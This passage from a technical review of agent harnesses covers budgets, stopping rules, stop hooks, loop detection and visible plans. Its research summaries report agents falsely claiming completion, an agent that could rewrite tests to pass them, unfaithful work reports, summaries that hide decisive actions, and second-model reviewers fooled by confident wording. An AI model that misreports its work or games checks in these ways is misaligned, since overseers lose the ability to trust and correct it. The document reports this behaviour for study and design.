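| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 calls per tool improved accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The agent left most of the larger allowance unused, averaging about 14 searches per question, because it stopped once it thought it had an answer or was stuck. At a cap of 50, fewer than 1% of questions reached the limit.

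With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent did about as well as the ReAct agent with a cap of 100 and cost 31% less. But when both had a cap of 10, the agent with the tracker cost more, at 6.8 cents compared with 5.2. The tracker therefore led the agent to spend more at a given cap, but also to get better results for the money.

The tracked agent made about 1.1 more calls per question, which added 0.11 cents in tool fees, so tokens account for the other 1.5 cents or so of the increase. The agent opened nearly twice as many pages, and a full web page usually contains much more text than a list of search results.

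With the tracker, accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. This consistency is more persuasive than any single result, since a difference of a point or two on one benchmark could be chance. At a cap of 100, for example, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, but both figures have a margin of 1.2 points across three runs.

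### When the cap is tight

The tracker had a much larger effect on a programming agent. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and capped the total number of commands it could run.

| Agent | Cap | Tasks solved | Calls used | Token cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5 cents |
| Without tracker | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4 cents |
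| Without tracker | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6 cents |
| With tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9 cents |
| With tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3 cents |

At a cap of 50 calls, the tracker added 18.6 points at almost no extra cost. Without it, the agent used an average of 46 calls, so the cap must have cut many runs short. An agent that knows it has ten calls left can stop reading files and start editing in time. This is probably why the tracker helped more here than in web search, where the agent seldom reached its cap.

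Allowing ten more calls without telling the agent about them achieved nearly as much: it raised the success rate to 53.2% and added about 2 cents to the cost of each task. An operator whose agent often reaches its cap can therefore show it the count, raise the cap or do both.

A test on retail customer service showed a similar pattern. With a cap of ten calls, the tracker raised the average success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47.8% to 55.5%, while the number of calls fell from 6.29 to 5.38. At a cap of 30, which the agent rarely needed, the gain was only 2.4 points.

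### Urging an agent to use what is left

If an agent stops with most of its budget unspent, the harness can push it to continue. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the harness responded to each proposed answer with a message that began "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and told the agent to explore other sources. The harness kept sending these messages until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. The ReAct agent's accuracy improved with the messages and then levelled off, but with the tracker it continued to rise.

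The harness sends this message whether the proposed answer is right or wrong. On BrowseComp, most first answers were wrong, so another search was often worth trying. On easy questions, the same message would mostly lead to searches that confirm correct answers, and it might occasionally cause the agent to abandon a correct answer.

The operator can also spend the leftover budget on separate attempts and take the most common answer. Liu and colleagues tried this with a cap of 50 calls per attempt. The agent with the tracker was more accurate at the same cost, so the tracker helped with repeated attempts as well as longer ones.

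### BATS: plan, verify, then continue or change course

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS, short for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling, around the tracker. It works in four stages:

1. **Plan.** The agent sorts the clues in the question into those that can produce candidates and those that can only check them. Suppose a question asks for a chess player, born in the 1950s, who became a lawyer and once missed a match because of snow. The birth date and profession would help find candidates, but the agent should leave the snow until it has someone to check. It keeps a branching checklist of pending, completed and failed steps, with the calls each one used.
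2. **Verify.** When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt asks the model to go through the clues and mark each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
3. **Decide.** If the answer satisfies every clue, the system stores it. If a few clues remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget remains, the agent continues. If it has reached a contradiction or a dead end, or can't afford to pursue its current plan, it starts again with a different one. A summary of what went wrong helps it avoid repeating the same searches.
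4. **Choose.** The system keeps making new attempts until one of the budgets runs out, even after it has found a verified answer. A language model then chooses among the verified answers.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 100 calls per tool, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions, compared with 12.6% for ReAct. It also raised accuracy from 31.5% to 46.0% on a Chinese version of the benchmark.

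BATS and ReAct had the same budget, but BATS spent roughly 11 times as much on each BrowseComp question. It averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits, at a cost of about $1.10. Comparing BATS with repeated attempts that cost the same is fairer, and BATS was still more accurate. On the Chinese benchmark, a version of BATS that stopped at the first verified answer reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents a question. Repeated attempts with a majority vote cost more than 50 cents a question to do about as well.

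Results for partial versions of BATS suggest that almost half of its 12-point gain on BrowseComp came from continuing after the first verified answer. Adding only the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Planning and verification raised it to 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first verified answer. Spending the rest of the budget on new attempts added another 5.9 points. BATS is therefore better described as a way to use up a large budget productively than as a way to save money.

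These results on search tasks come from 2025 models that got most of the questions wrong. A newer model that already searches persistently may gain less from the same additions.

### When every call has a price

An agent may also have to decide which tasks are worth a paid call. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this decision into need (whether the model can answer well without the tool), utility (how much the tool would improve the answer) and affordability (whether the improvement justifies the price). In one test, models could search the web when writing descriptions of 500 names and terms from real chat logs.

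When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, already had a highly accurate description, forcing it to search made the description less accurate in 32% of cases. For example, it correctly described "Sky Blue" as a colour without searching. When it was forced to search, the results were mostly about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so it described the club instead and its factuality score fell from 1 to 0.58.

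The researchers gave six open models an imaginary $10,000 for the 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $50 each, for example, a model could afford 200 searches. When the prompt stated how many searches the model could still afford, most models searched less as the price rose, but they regularly exceeded the budget. When the prompt instead gave the total budget, the price and the number of searches so far, and left the calculation to the model, none of the six kept its searching under control.

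The models also used their searches on the wrong questions. Wu, Lee and colleagues compared the models' choices with an ideal allocation based on how much each search actually helped, and found only weak agreement. No agent could match this ideal, because it depends on results that the agent sees only after searching.

As a remedy, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict need from a model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while reading the question. When searches were available for 40% of the questions, using them on the questions with the greatest predicted need raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 0.67 to 0.71. Part of this gain may come from the classifier's ranking the questions as a set, which is easier than deciding on each one in order, as the model had to. The method also requires access to the hidden state, which companies generally don't provide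 for their closed models. Predicting utility was harder than predicting need, because utility depends on what the tool will return.

### How often agents break a hard budget

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured overspending on individual tasks. It used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, in which an agent fulfils a request by calling online services. Each task had a budget of 50 units and about 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50, so the budget rarely covered more than a few calls. A run that went over budget counted as a failure, however good its answer was.

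| Method | Within budget, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Within budget, GPT-5 nano | Solved, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total in the prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
| BATS, with the budget enforced | 100% | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Showing the agents their spending helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on nearly a third of the tasks. It often retried a failing call or explored without making progress. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, went over budget on about one task in eight. Liu, Tian and colleagues attribute its better compliance to excessive caution, since it solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

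INTENT, the method the paper proposes, checks each call before the harness runs it. A separate model, trained on records of earlier tool calls, simulates the rest of the run, assuming that every call returns what the agent needs. This produces a list of the calls the agent seems to be planning. The same model also estimates the probability, *ρ*, that each call will succeed.

An agent usually retries a call that fails. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *ρ*, the expected cost of eventually succeeding is *c*/*ρ*. A tool that costs 10 units and works half the time should therefore count as 20. INTENT adds up these amounts and allows the next call only if

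*γ* Σ *c*ₖ/*ρ*ₖ ≤ remaining budget

where *γ* sets how cautious the check is. If the total is too high, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the projected sequence, so that it can look for a cheaper route.

INTENT used 1.7 times as many tokens as the agent without price information on GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many on GPT-5 nano. BATS used 4.1 and 5.8 times as many, respectively. On GPT-5 nano, BATS also solved fewer tasks than a simpler method that abandons any approach that would exceed the budget (52.8% against 57.2%), so its success in web search evidently doesn't carry over to every setting. The prices in this experiment were artificial. Both models are also small, and larger ones might keep to a budget more reliably.

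### Another search, or an answer?

A search may fit within the budget and still not be worth what it costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents to an operator, a wrong one is worth nothing, and another search costs 2 cents including tokens. The agent's current answer is 60% likely to be right. Another search has a 25% chance of settling the question, and otherwise the agent learns nothing.

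If the agent answers now, the expected value is 0.60 × 50 = 30 cents. If it searches once and then answers, the probability of being right rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. The expected value is then 35 cents, or 33 cents after paying for the search, so the agent should search.

If that search fails, the next one will probably be less promising, because the agent has already tried the most obvious query. At a 10% chance of success, a search adds 0.10 × 0.40 × 50 = 2 cents, which only covers its cost. At 5% it adds 1 cent, so the agent should answer. In general, another search is worthwhile if

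*q*(1 − *p*)*V* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the search settles the question, *p* is the probability that the current answer is right, *V* is the value of a correct answer and *c* is the cost of the search.

The unused budget doesn't appear in this formula. An agent with 80 searches left should answer once the chance of success falls to 5%, even though a message about its remaining budget would push it to continue. When the budget is nearly used up, the cost *c* also has to include the lost opportunity, because the last search might be worth more on another part of the task.

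INTENT checks only whether a plan fits the budget, so it can give a different result. In this example, the expected cost of searching until one search succeeds is 2/0.25 = 8 cents. With 6 cents left and *γ* set to 1, INTENT would block the first search, even though a single attempt has a net value of 3 cents. With *γ* at 0.7, the estimate would be 5.6 cents and INTENT would allow the search.

A controller can use the value of the next action directly. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built one for questions that require several connected facts. At each step it chooses between searching, splitting the question into parts and answering, under separate limits on tool calls and output tokens. It scores each action roughly as

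score = max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) / cost

"Progress" is a language model's estimate of how much the action would help. "Structure" covers signs such as a missing link between two facts or an agent repeating the same steps. The penalty makes searching and splitting less attractive as the budget tightens, and fixed rules block premature answers. The operator doesn't have to train the controller, because the weights are set by hand.

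Fang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions, with three models and four budget levels. Overall, it did better than four other methods under the same limits, although the gains shrank for some models and question sets. Most of the improvement came from the budget penalty. The score is only a rough substitute for the calculation above, since nobody knows the true values of *p* and *q* during a run.

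### Can agents predict what they still need?

To pace itself, an agent must also estimate how much work remains. Without that estimate, it can't tell whether 20,000 remaining tokens are enough. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this ability in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Instant.

The researchers first let each agent work without a budget limit and recorded the run. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the record up to that point and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or answer that it could no longer complete the task. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software issues from SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

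The models' ranges usually missed the true figure. On software issues, GPT-5.2 Instant's range contained it 44.3% of the time and Opus 4.7's 30.3%. The highest rate for any model on any type of task was 50.2%. Ranges that missed were more often too low than too high, for every model on every type of task.

Opus 4.7 answered the most research questions correctly (75.8%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted its own remaining needs more accurately. In the warehouse task, a simple projection of average spending so far over the remaining turns was often as accurate about money as the models' own forecasts. A harness could calculate this without asking the model, but only when the number of remaining turns is known.

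The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings could save money. Stopping each run the first time the model labelled the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs later succeeded. Lin and colleagues calculated these savings from recorded runs. A live agent would also use tokens to make a forecast at every turn.

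Training improved some of these skills more than others. On the box-pushing puzzles, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% after training on examples. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training with reinforcement learning. Results on other tasks varied from 78.5% for warehouse costs to zero for software issues. Models trained on one type of task kept only 17–36% of their score on another, so an operator would probably need training data from the agent's own work.

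### What a visible budget can't do

Showing a model its budget adds little overhead and mainly improves pacing. Operators should expect the largest gains where a cap often cuts runs short, as in the programming test, and gains of a point or two where agents stop well before the cap. The harness should calculate and state the remaining amount, since the models in the price experiment handled a remaining amount better than a total and a price.

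The harness still has to enforce the budget. An external controller can also help an agent find a cheaper route or make use of a second attempt, as INTENT and BATS do, but the operator pays for the extra model calls. For a short task with a generous cap, a counter and a hard limit are probably enough.

Models seem to need training to better forecast how much budget a task will need, and even trained models often get the amount wrong. Until they improve, it is probably safer for operators to base budgets on past runs of similar tasks than on the agent's own estimate.

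## How can an agent tell that it should stop?

A budget limits how long a run can continue, but most runs end before reaching that limit, when the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic's Agent SDK then labels the result "success", which means only that the model finished normally. A correct fix, a wrong fix and a message explaining that no fix is possible would all get the same label.

An agent can have four good reasons to stop, and each calls for different evidence.

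| Reason to stop | Condition that someone can check | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The task is done | The named tests pass, and the agent hasn't altered them | The tests miss part of the request, so the agent stops too early |
| Nothing needed doing | The reported fault no longer occurs | The agent tries one case, while the fault remains in another |
| The task can't be done | The agent names an obstacle it can't remove, such as a missing password | The agent gives up on something that was only difficult |
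| More work isn't worth its cost | The number of failing tests hasn't fallen for ten turns | The agent stops just before a slow approach would have worked |

### When the bug is already fixed

Most coding benchmarks can't test whether an agent recognizes that nothing needs fixing, because every task contains a real bug. Real projects also contain outdated bug reports. For example, two people may report the same bug, and the developer who fixes it may close only one of the reports.

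*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark built from 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each project already contains the original developers' fix when the agent starts. The agent passes if it abstains, meaning it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it may still edit comments, documentation and tests.

In the researchers' tests, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B made needless edits in 35% to 65% of tasks. They did so even though they could run the project's tests and the fix was the latest entry in the project's history.

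The wording of the prompt made a large difference:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 mini abstained | Sonnet 4.6 abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is absent, say so and change nothing | 88.5% | 80.5% |

When instructed only to reproduce the bug before fixing it, GPT-5.4 mini edited more often and Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. The prompt didn't cover what to do if the bug didn't appear. Adding an instruction for that case reduced needless edits.

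Sonnet 4.6 often edited code that it knew was correct. GPT-5.4 classified Sonnet's behaviour in each run and found that Sonnet recognized the bug as fixed in 79.5% of runs with the reproduce-only prompt and 81.0% with the prompt that allowed no change. The gap in abstention was much larger, with Sonnet abstaining in 65.5% of runs with the first prompt and 80.5% with the second. This pattern suggests that the agent's idea of success mattered more than its diagnosis, although GPT-5.4 missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human readers found in a sample.

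Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency an action bias. They think it probably comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change, although they didn't test that explanation.

Raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort from low to extra high barely helped. Its abstention rate went from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about seven points. The main comparison also used extra-high effort and gave 60.5%. The paper doesn't explain why the two extra-high results differ, but the difference could easily be chance.

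Evidence that the bug was gone helped somewhat. When the project already contained a correct test for the bug, GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 70.0% of tasks with the plain report. When the researchers removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software it needed, the rate fell to 52.5%. With the prompt that allowed no change, the model still abstained in 85.0% of tasks under those conditions.

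### The cost of permission to do nothing

The successful prompt also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. In another test, on 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied patches from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, that had failed to fix the bugs. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly made no change in 77.3% of these tasks with the plain report and in 93.6% with the successful prompt. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%.

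GPT-5.4 mini edited fully fixed code more often than partly fixed code, even with the plain report. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a careful maintainer would edit the partly fixed code more often. On the original, unpatched bugs, the successful prompt didn't reduce either model's success rate.

A partial fix can easily pass a quick check. Suppose a bug report says a program crashes on empty files, and an earlier patch handles empty text files but not empty spreadsheets. An agent that tries an empty text file will see no crash and may close the report.

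An operator could ask for stronger evidence before the agent says that nothing needs doing. The agent could test every case in the bug report and run the same tests on an older version of the code, where they should fail. If they pass there too, they don't detect the bug. This would take longer, and a bug report that mentions only one case could still mislead the agent.

### Stopping with the job unfinished

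Agents can also make the opposite mistake and stop while work remains, often claiming that everything is finished. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) measured this in *Multi-step SWE* on 69 long programming tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading a program from one version of a language to the next, and the agent has two to four hours per step. They tested nine models at the highest effort their harnesses supported.

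Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the available time. The researchers classified a sample of 2,157 final reports to find out why agents had stopped:

| How the failed step ended | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent reported it complete and named no shortcoming | 52% |
| The agent named failing checks or missing features, but stopped anyway | 26% |
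| No final report | 19% |
| The agent cited the time limit | 3% |

When agents stopped despite known gaps in their work, they had a median of 66 minutes left. An agent that reports the gaps is at least honest, and the user can ask for the missing parts. If it falsely reports that the work is complete, the user has no reason to look further.

An agent's claim of completion was weak evidence of success. Of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a shortcoming, 57% failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's claims were more informative: 26% of the steps it reported this way failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. The benchmark counts a whole step as a failure if one check fails, so some of the failed steps may have been nearly right.

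Telling an agent to work longer may not be enough. When the same model passed a step on one attempt and failed it on another, the two attempts took about the same time. Zeng, Liu and Lin found that successful agents more often compared their work with an independent standard, while failing agents relied on their own expectations. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max swapped two parts of an email command to match a test it had written itself, although the official specification was in its working folder.

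Agents outside programming also falsely claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agent falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The telecom tasks differ in other ways, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

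In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming to have completed the task, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed attempts the same way. The agents had often received enough evidence to recognize the failure. A separate model that saw only the final camera images the agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

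An agent can also report that it is done when the code works but the task is unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests could not detect that the agent had uploaded the work to a branch in the wrong place and so hadn't updated the request for review as it was supposed to.

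### Checks outside the model

An operator can have the harness check the work before it lets the run end. Claude Code's `/goal` command does this with a second model. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". As Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains, a small, fast model then reads the conversation each time the agent would normally stop, and returns one of three verdicts:

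- **Met:** the harness clears the goal and returns control to the user.
- **Not yet met:** the harness sends the agent back to work, with the reason as guidance.
- **Impossible:** the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

The second model can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends stating a measurable end state, how to prove it has been reached, and any constraints on how the agent gets there. One of its examples is that the agent must not modify other test files. Without such a rule, an agent could make a failing test pass by rewriting the test.

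A stop hook is a script or prompt that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. It can be stricter than a check that relies on what the agent has shown, because a script can run the tests itself. Anthropic's guide to hooks suggests having a Claude model evaluate conditions that need judgement.

Models are much less reliable at judging whether code is correct than at reading a test result. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

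Confident language can also mislead a second model that reviews the agent's work. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on a standard measure of how well such judgements separate false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models gave higher completion scores to conversations that contained phrases such as "successfully", whatever the outcome. An operator who uses a second model should probably have it read database records or test output, not the agent's closing message.

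### What sending the agent back achieves

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much a reliable check would help. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 programming requests, and the agent builds each request on the code left by the previous ones. If the agent doesn't notice a mistake, the next request starts from broken code and fails about twice as often.

Working alone, the agents completed an average of 51% of the chains. In another version, hidden tests checked the agent's work on each request. If the work failed, the harness reported only that verification had failed and gave the agent one chance to repair it. The average rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the repairs also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 points.

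Repeating the same message had diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one message to between 54% and 59% after eight, but no round after the fourth added more than three points. One message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rejections without details. A useful check should therefore tell the agent what failed.

When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, the completion rate fell by at most two points, because the agent's unnecessary repairs nearly always left the code working. Rejecting half of the correct work removed most of the benefit.

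### When the check is incomplete

The hidden tests in these experiments defined success, but an operator's tests usually cover only part of what the user wants. An agent that must continue until the tests pass will then stop with the untested part unfinished. In one *Multi-step SWE* run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every test the model could see. Only two of those tests covered floats (elements that text flows around), compared with 22 of the hidden tests, and the program sized floats incorrectly.

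Writing more of its own tests doesn't necessarily help an agent, because those tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. In one passing run, Claude Opus 5.5 instead obtained an independent test suite for the encryption protocol it was implementing and fixed the bugs the suite revealed. When a new version of a program is supposed to behave identically to the old one, comparing their outputs on the same inputs can also provide an independent check.

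Checks on individual actions can also miss a failed task, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still put the object in the wrong place. *RUIBench* reports that telling the agent which robot actions had failed only lowered the share of failed attempts in which the agent claimed to have completed the task from 87.5% to 81.2%.

A faulty check can also keep an agent working after it has finished. If a stop hook looks for a file the agent cannot create, the hook will reject every attempt to end the run. By default, Claude Code breaks this cycle after eight rejections in a row and warns the user.

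### When the task can't be done

An obstacle that only a person can remove is the clearest evidence that an agent should stop. Claude Code clears a goal if the user's login fails, the account runs out of credit, the model is unavailable or the conversation is still too long after the harness tries to summarize it. It keeps the goal active after a rate limit or an overloaded server, because these problems may go away on their own. Operators could apply the same distinction to their own tools, so that the agent retries after a timeout but ends the run after a refused password.

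Other cases need judgement. The model behind `/goal` can judge that a condition will never hold, but Anthropic doesn't publish how often it is right. If it is wrong, the user gets a failure report for a task that the agent might have finished with another approach. Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing when they can't succeed, as when they kept trying to install software without network access.

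A harness can require the agent to state why it is stopping. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of robot control, the agent ends an attempt by calling a tool named `done`, either when it has finished or when it can't proceed. It must also state whether it succeeded, so the harness can distinguish an admitted failure from a claimed success.

The agent may still choose the wrong label. Advani also examined tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success when they finished. The other two recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs that had a label. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, but an agent's label still needs an outside check.

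### Repetition without progress

Some agents rarely stop on their own. In *CodeActionBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 kept running in 69 of 75 attempts until it reached a limit on tool calls or time. A harness can sometimes stop such a run earlier by detecting repeated actions.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a definition that software can check without a model. If *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is its result, then step *t* is a repeat when

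(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*

A run contains a loop if it has at least one repeat. Runs with loops failed more often in all six models compared. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of runs with loops failed, compared with 12% of runs without them. Loops waste steps, but hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so removing the loops wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

Agents loop more when the harness shortens their history. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the agent's latest completed call, and the chance that the agent would repeat that call in its next action rose from 3.3% to 48.8%.

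The harness can refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result instead. This avoids running the tool again, but Qwen3-8B still requested a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. Chen and colleagues had more success training the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop over the repeated one. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the model needed about a third as many steps, but it solved hardly any more tasks.

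The exact definition can also flag useful work. If the test-fixing agent edits auth.ts, reruns the tests and gets the same three failures, the second test run counts as a repeat, even though the agent learned from it that the edit didn't help. An agent waiting for a slow job may also need to check the job's status several times. A more careful rule would restart the count after each edit and exempt tools that check on a job.

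OpenHands, an open-source harness, allows more repetition, treating an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That rule would miss an agent that alternates between two useless actions. *CANDID* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer through its screen, also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions. When a rule finds one, a model must confirm that the agent is making no progress before the harness intervenes. The model isn't given the rule's evidence, so that its judgment is independent.

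When a harness detects a loop, it can warn the agent before ending the run. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a harness that checks for repeated failing commands, recurring errors and rereading without edits. It sends the agent a message that identifies the repetition and tells it to try something different, then keeps checking. If the warning doesn't work, ending the run is reasonable, since another identical call is unlikely to be worth making.

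An agent can also do something new at every step and still make no progress. To catch this, the harness needs a measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests or unprocessed invoices, and a limit on how long that measure may go without improving. The limit has to allow for work that makes things worse at first. For example, an agent that reorganizes a program may break dozens of tests before its last edit fixes them all.

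## Do visible plans help people supervise an agent?

Someone watching a run can notice mistakes that no test or loop detector covers, such as an agent preparing to change a mobile app when the user meant only the website. To prevent such a mistake, that person has to know what the agent intends to do, which a visible plan can show. But in the largest of the user studies below, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

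### Four forms of visible plan

The simplest visible plan is a few sentences written before the first tool call. In the test-fixing run, the agent might write that it will run the tests, read auth.ts, correct the code and run the tests again. The user can see that it intends to change the code, not the tests. But the agent hasn't read anything yet, so the plan can't include a diagnosis.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write plans that users can see and to post short updates between tool calls. It calls both "tool preambles". A sample prompt tells the agent to restate the user's goal, outline each step, describe its edits as it makes them and finish with a summary distinct from the plan. Otherwise, a user could mistake planned steps for completed ones.

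A task list shows the steps and their status. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for Microsoft Excel in which the agent marks each step as pending, in progress or done.

Claude Code, Cursor and several other programming agents have a planning mode, in which the agent explores but edits nothing until a person approves its plan.

| Form | When a person sees it | What they can check | What remains hidden |
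|---|---|---|---|
| Opening plan | Before the first tool call | Whether the agent has understood the request | Whatever the agent has yet to discover |
| Progress messages | Between tool calls | What the agent is doing and its stated purpose | Options it rejected and results it doesn't mention |
| Task list | Throughout the run | Which steps the agent considers finished | Whether those steps are correct |
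| Planning mode | After exploration, before any edits | The approach, the files to change and the intended tests | Problems that appear only during the edits |

Only a planning mode makes the agent wait. With the other forms, the run continues unless someone interrupts it, so a user who is away from the screen may read the opening plan after the agent has carried it out.

### How a planning mode works

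*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical design. The main agent starts a planner, a subagent without tools for editing the project. The planner writes a file that covers the goal, the context, the files to change or create, the steps, the criteria for checking the result and the risks. The user approves this plan or asks for a revision. After approval, the main agent carries out the steps with its full set of tools. If a failing test reveals a deeper problem, the main agent can start the planner again.

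In an earlier version, a single agent switched in and out of planning mode. It sometimes failed to switch back and then couldn't edit anything until a person intervened. Kumar and colleagues found that a single agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They also divided the work between two agents, and the planning agent has no editing tools. Editing starts only when the user clicks a button, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

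### A plan is not the model's reasoning

OpenAI's guide includes sample output from GPT-5 for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The output contains a summary of the model's reasoning, a message to the user and a tool call. In the message, the model says it will give the temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, but in the tool call it requests only Fahrenheit. This isn't necessarily an error, because the model could convert the figure afterwards, but someone who read only the message would have a slightly wrong idea of what the model did.

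The model writes a plan or progress message for the reader, and the message may leave out considerations that affected the model's choice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's explanations may not match the process that produced its behaviour. A plan is therefore better evidence of what the agent is likely to do than of its reasons for doing it.

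*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a related problem with summaries. The system that acts may also write the explanation people use to judge the action, and its summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six original plans were flawed. The participants were split into four groups of roughly equal size. One group could only edit the plans, one could only correct the agent's actions during the run, one could do both, and one could do neither.

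Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% on average trusted the flawed plans, about the same share as trusted the sound ones, so their answers were almost useless for telling the two apart. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy.

Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent working alone still got the correct result 78% of the time. The currency task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction, yet at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but most people could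 easily overlook such a technical detail.

The table shows how often the result was correct when participants couldn't correct the agent's actions during the run.

| Task | Original plan | Plan left as it was | Participants could edit the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% |
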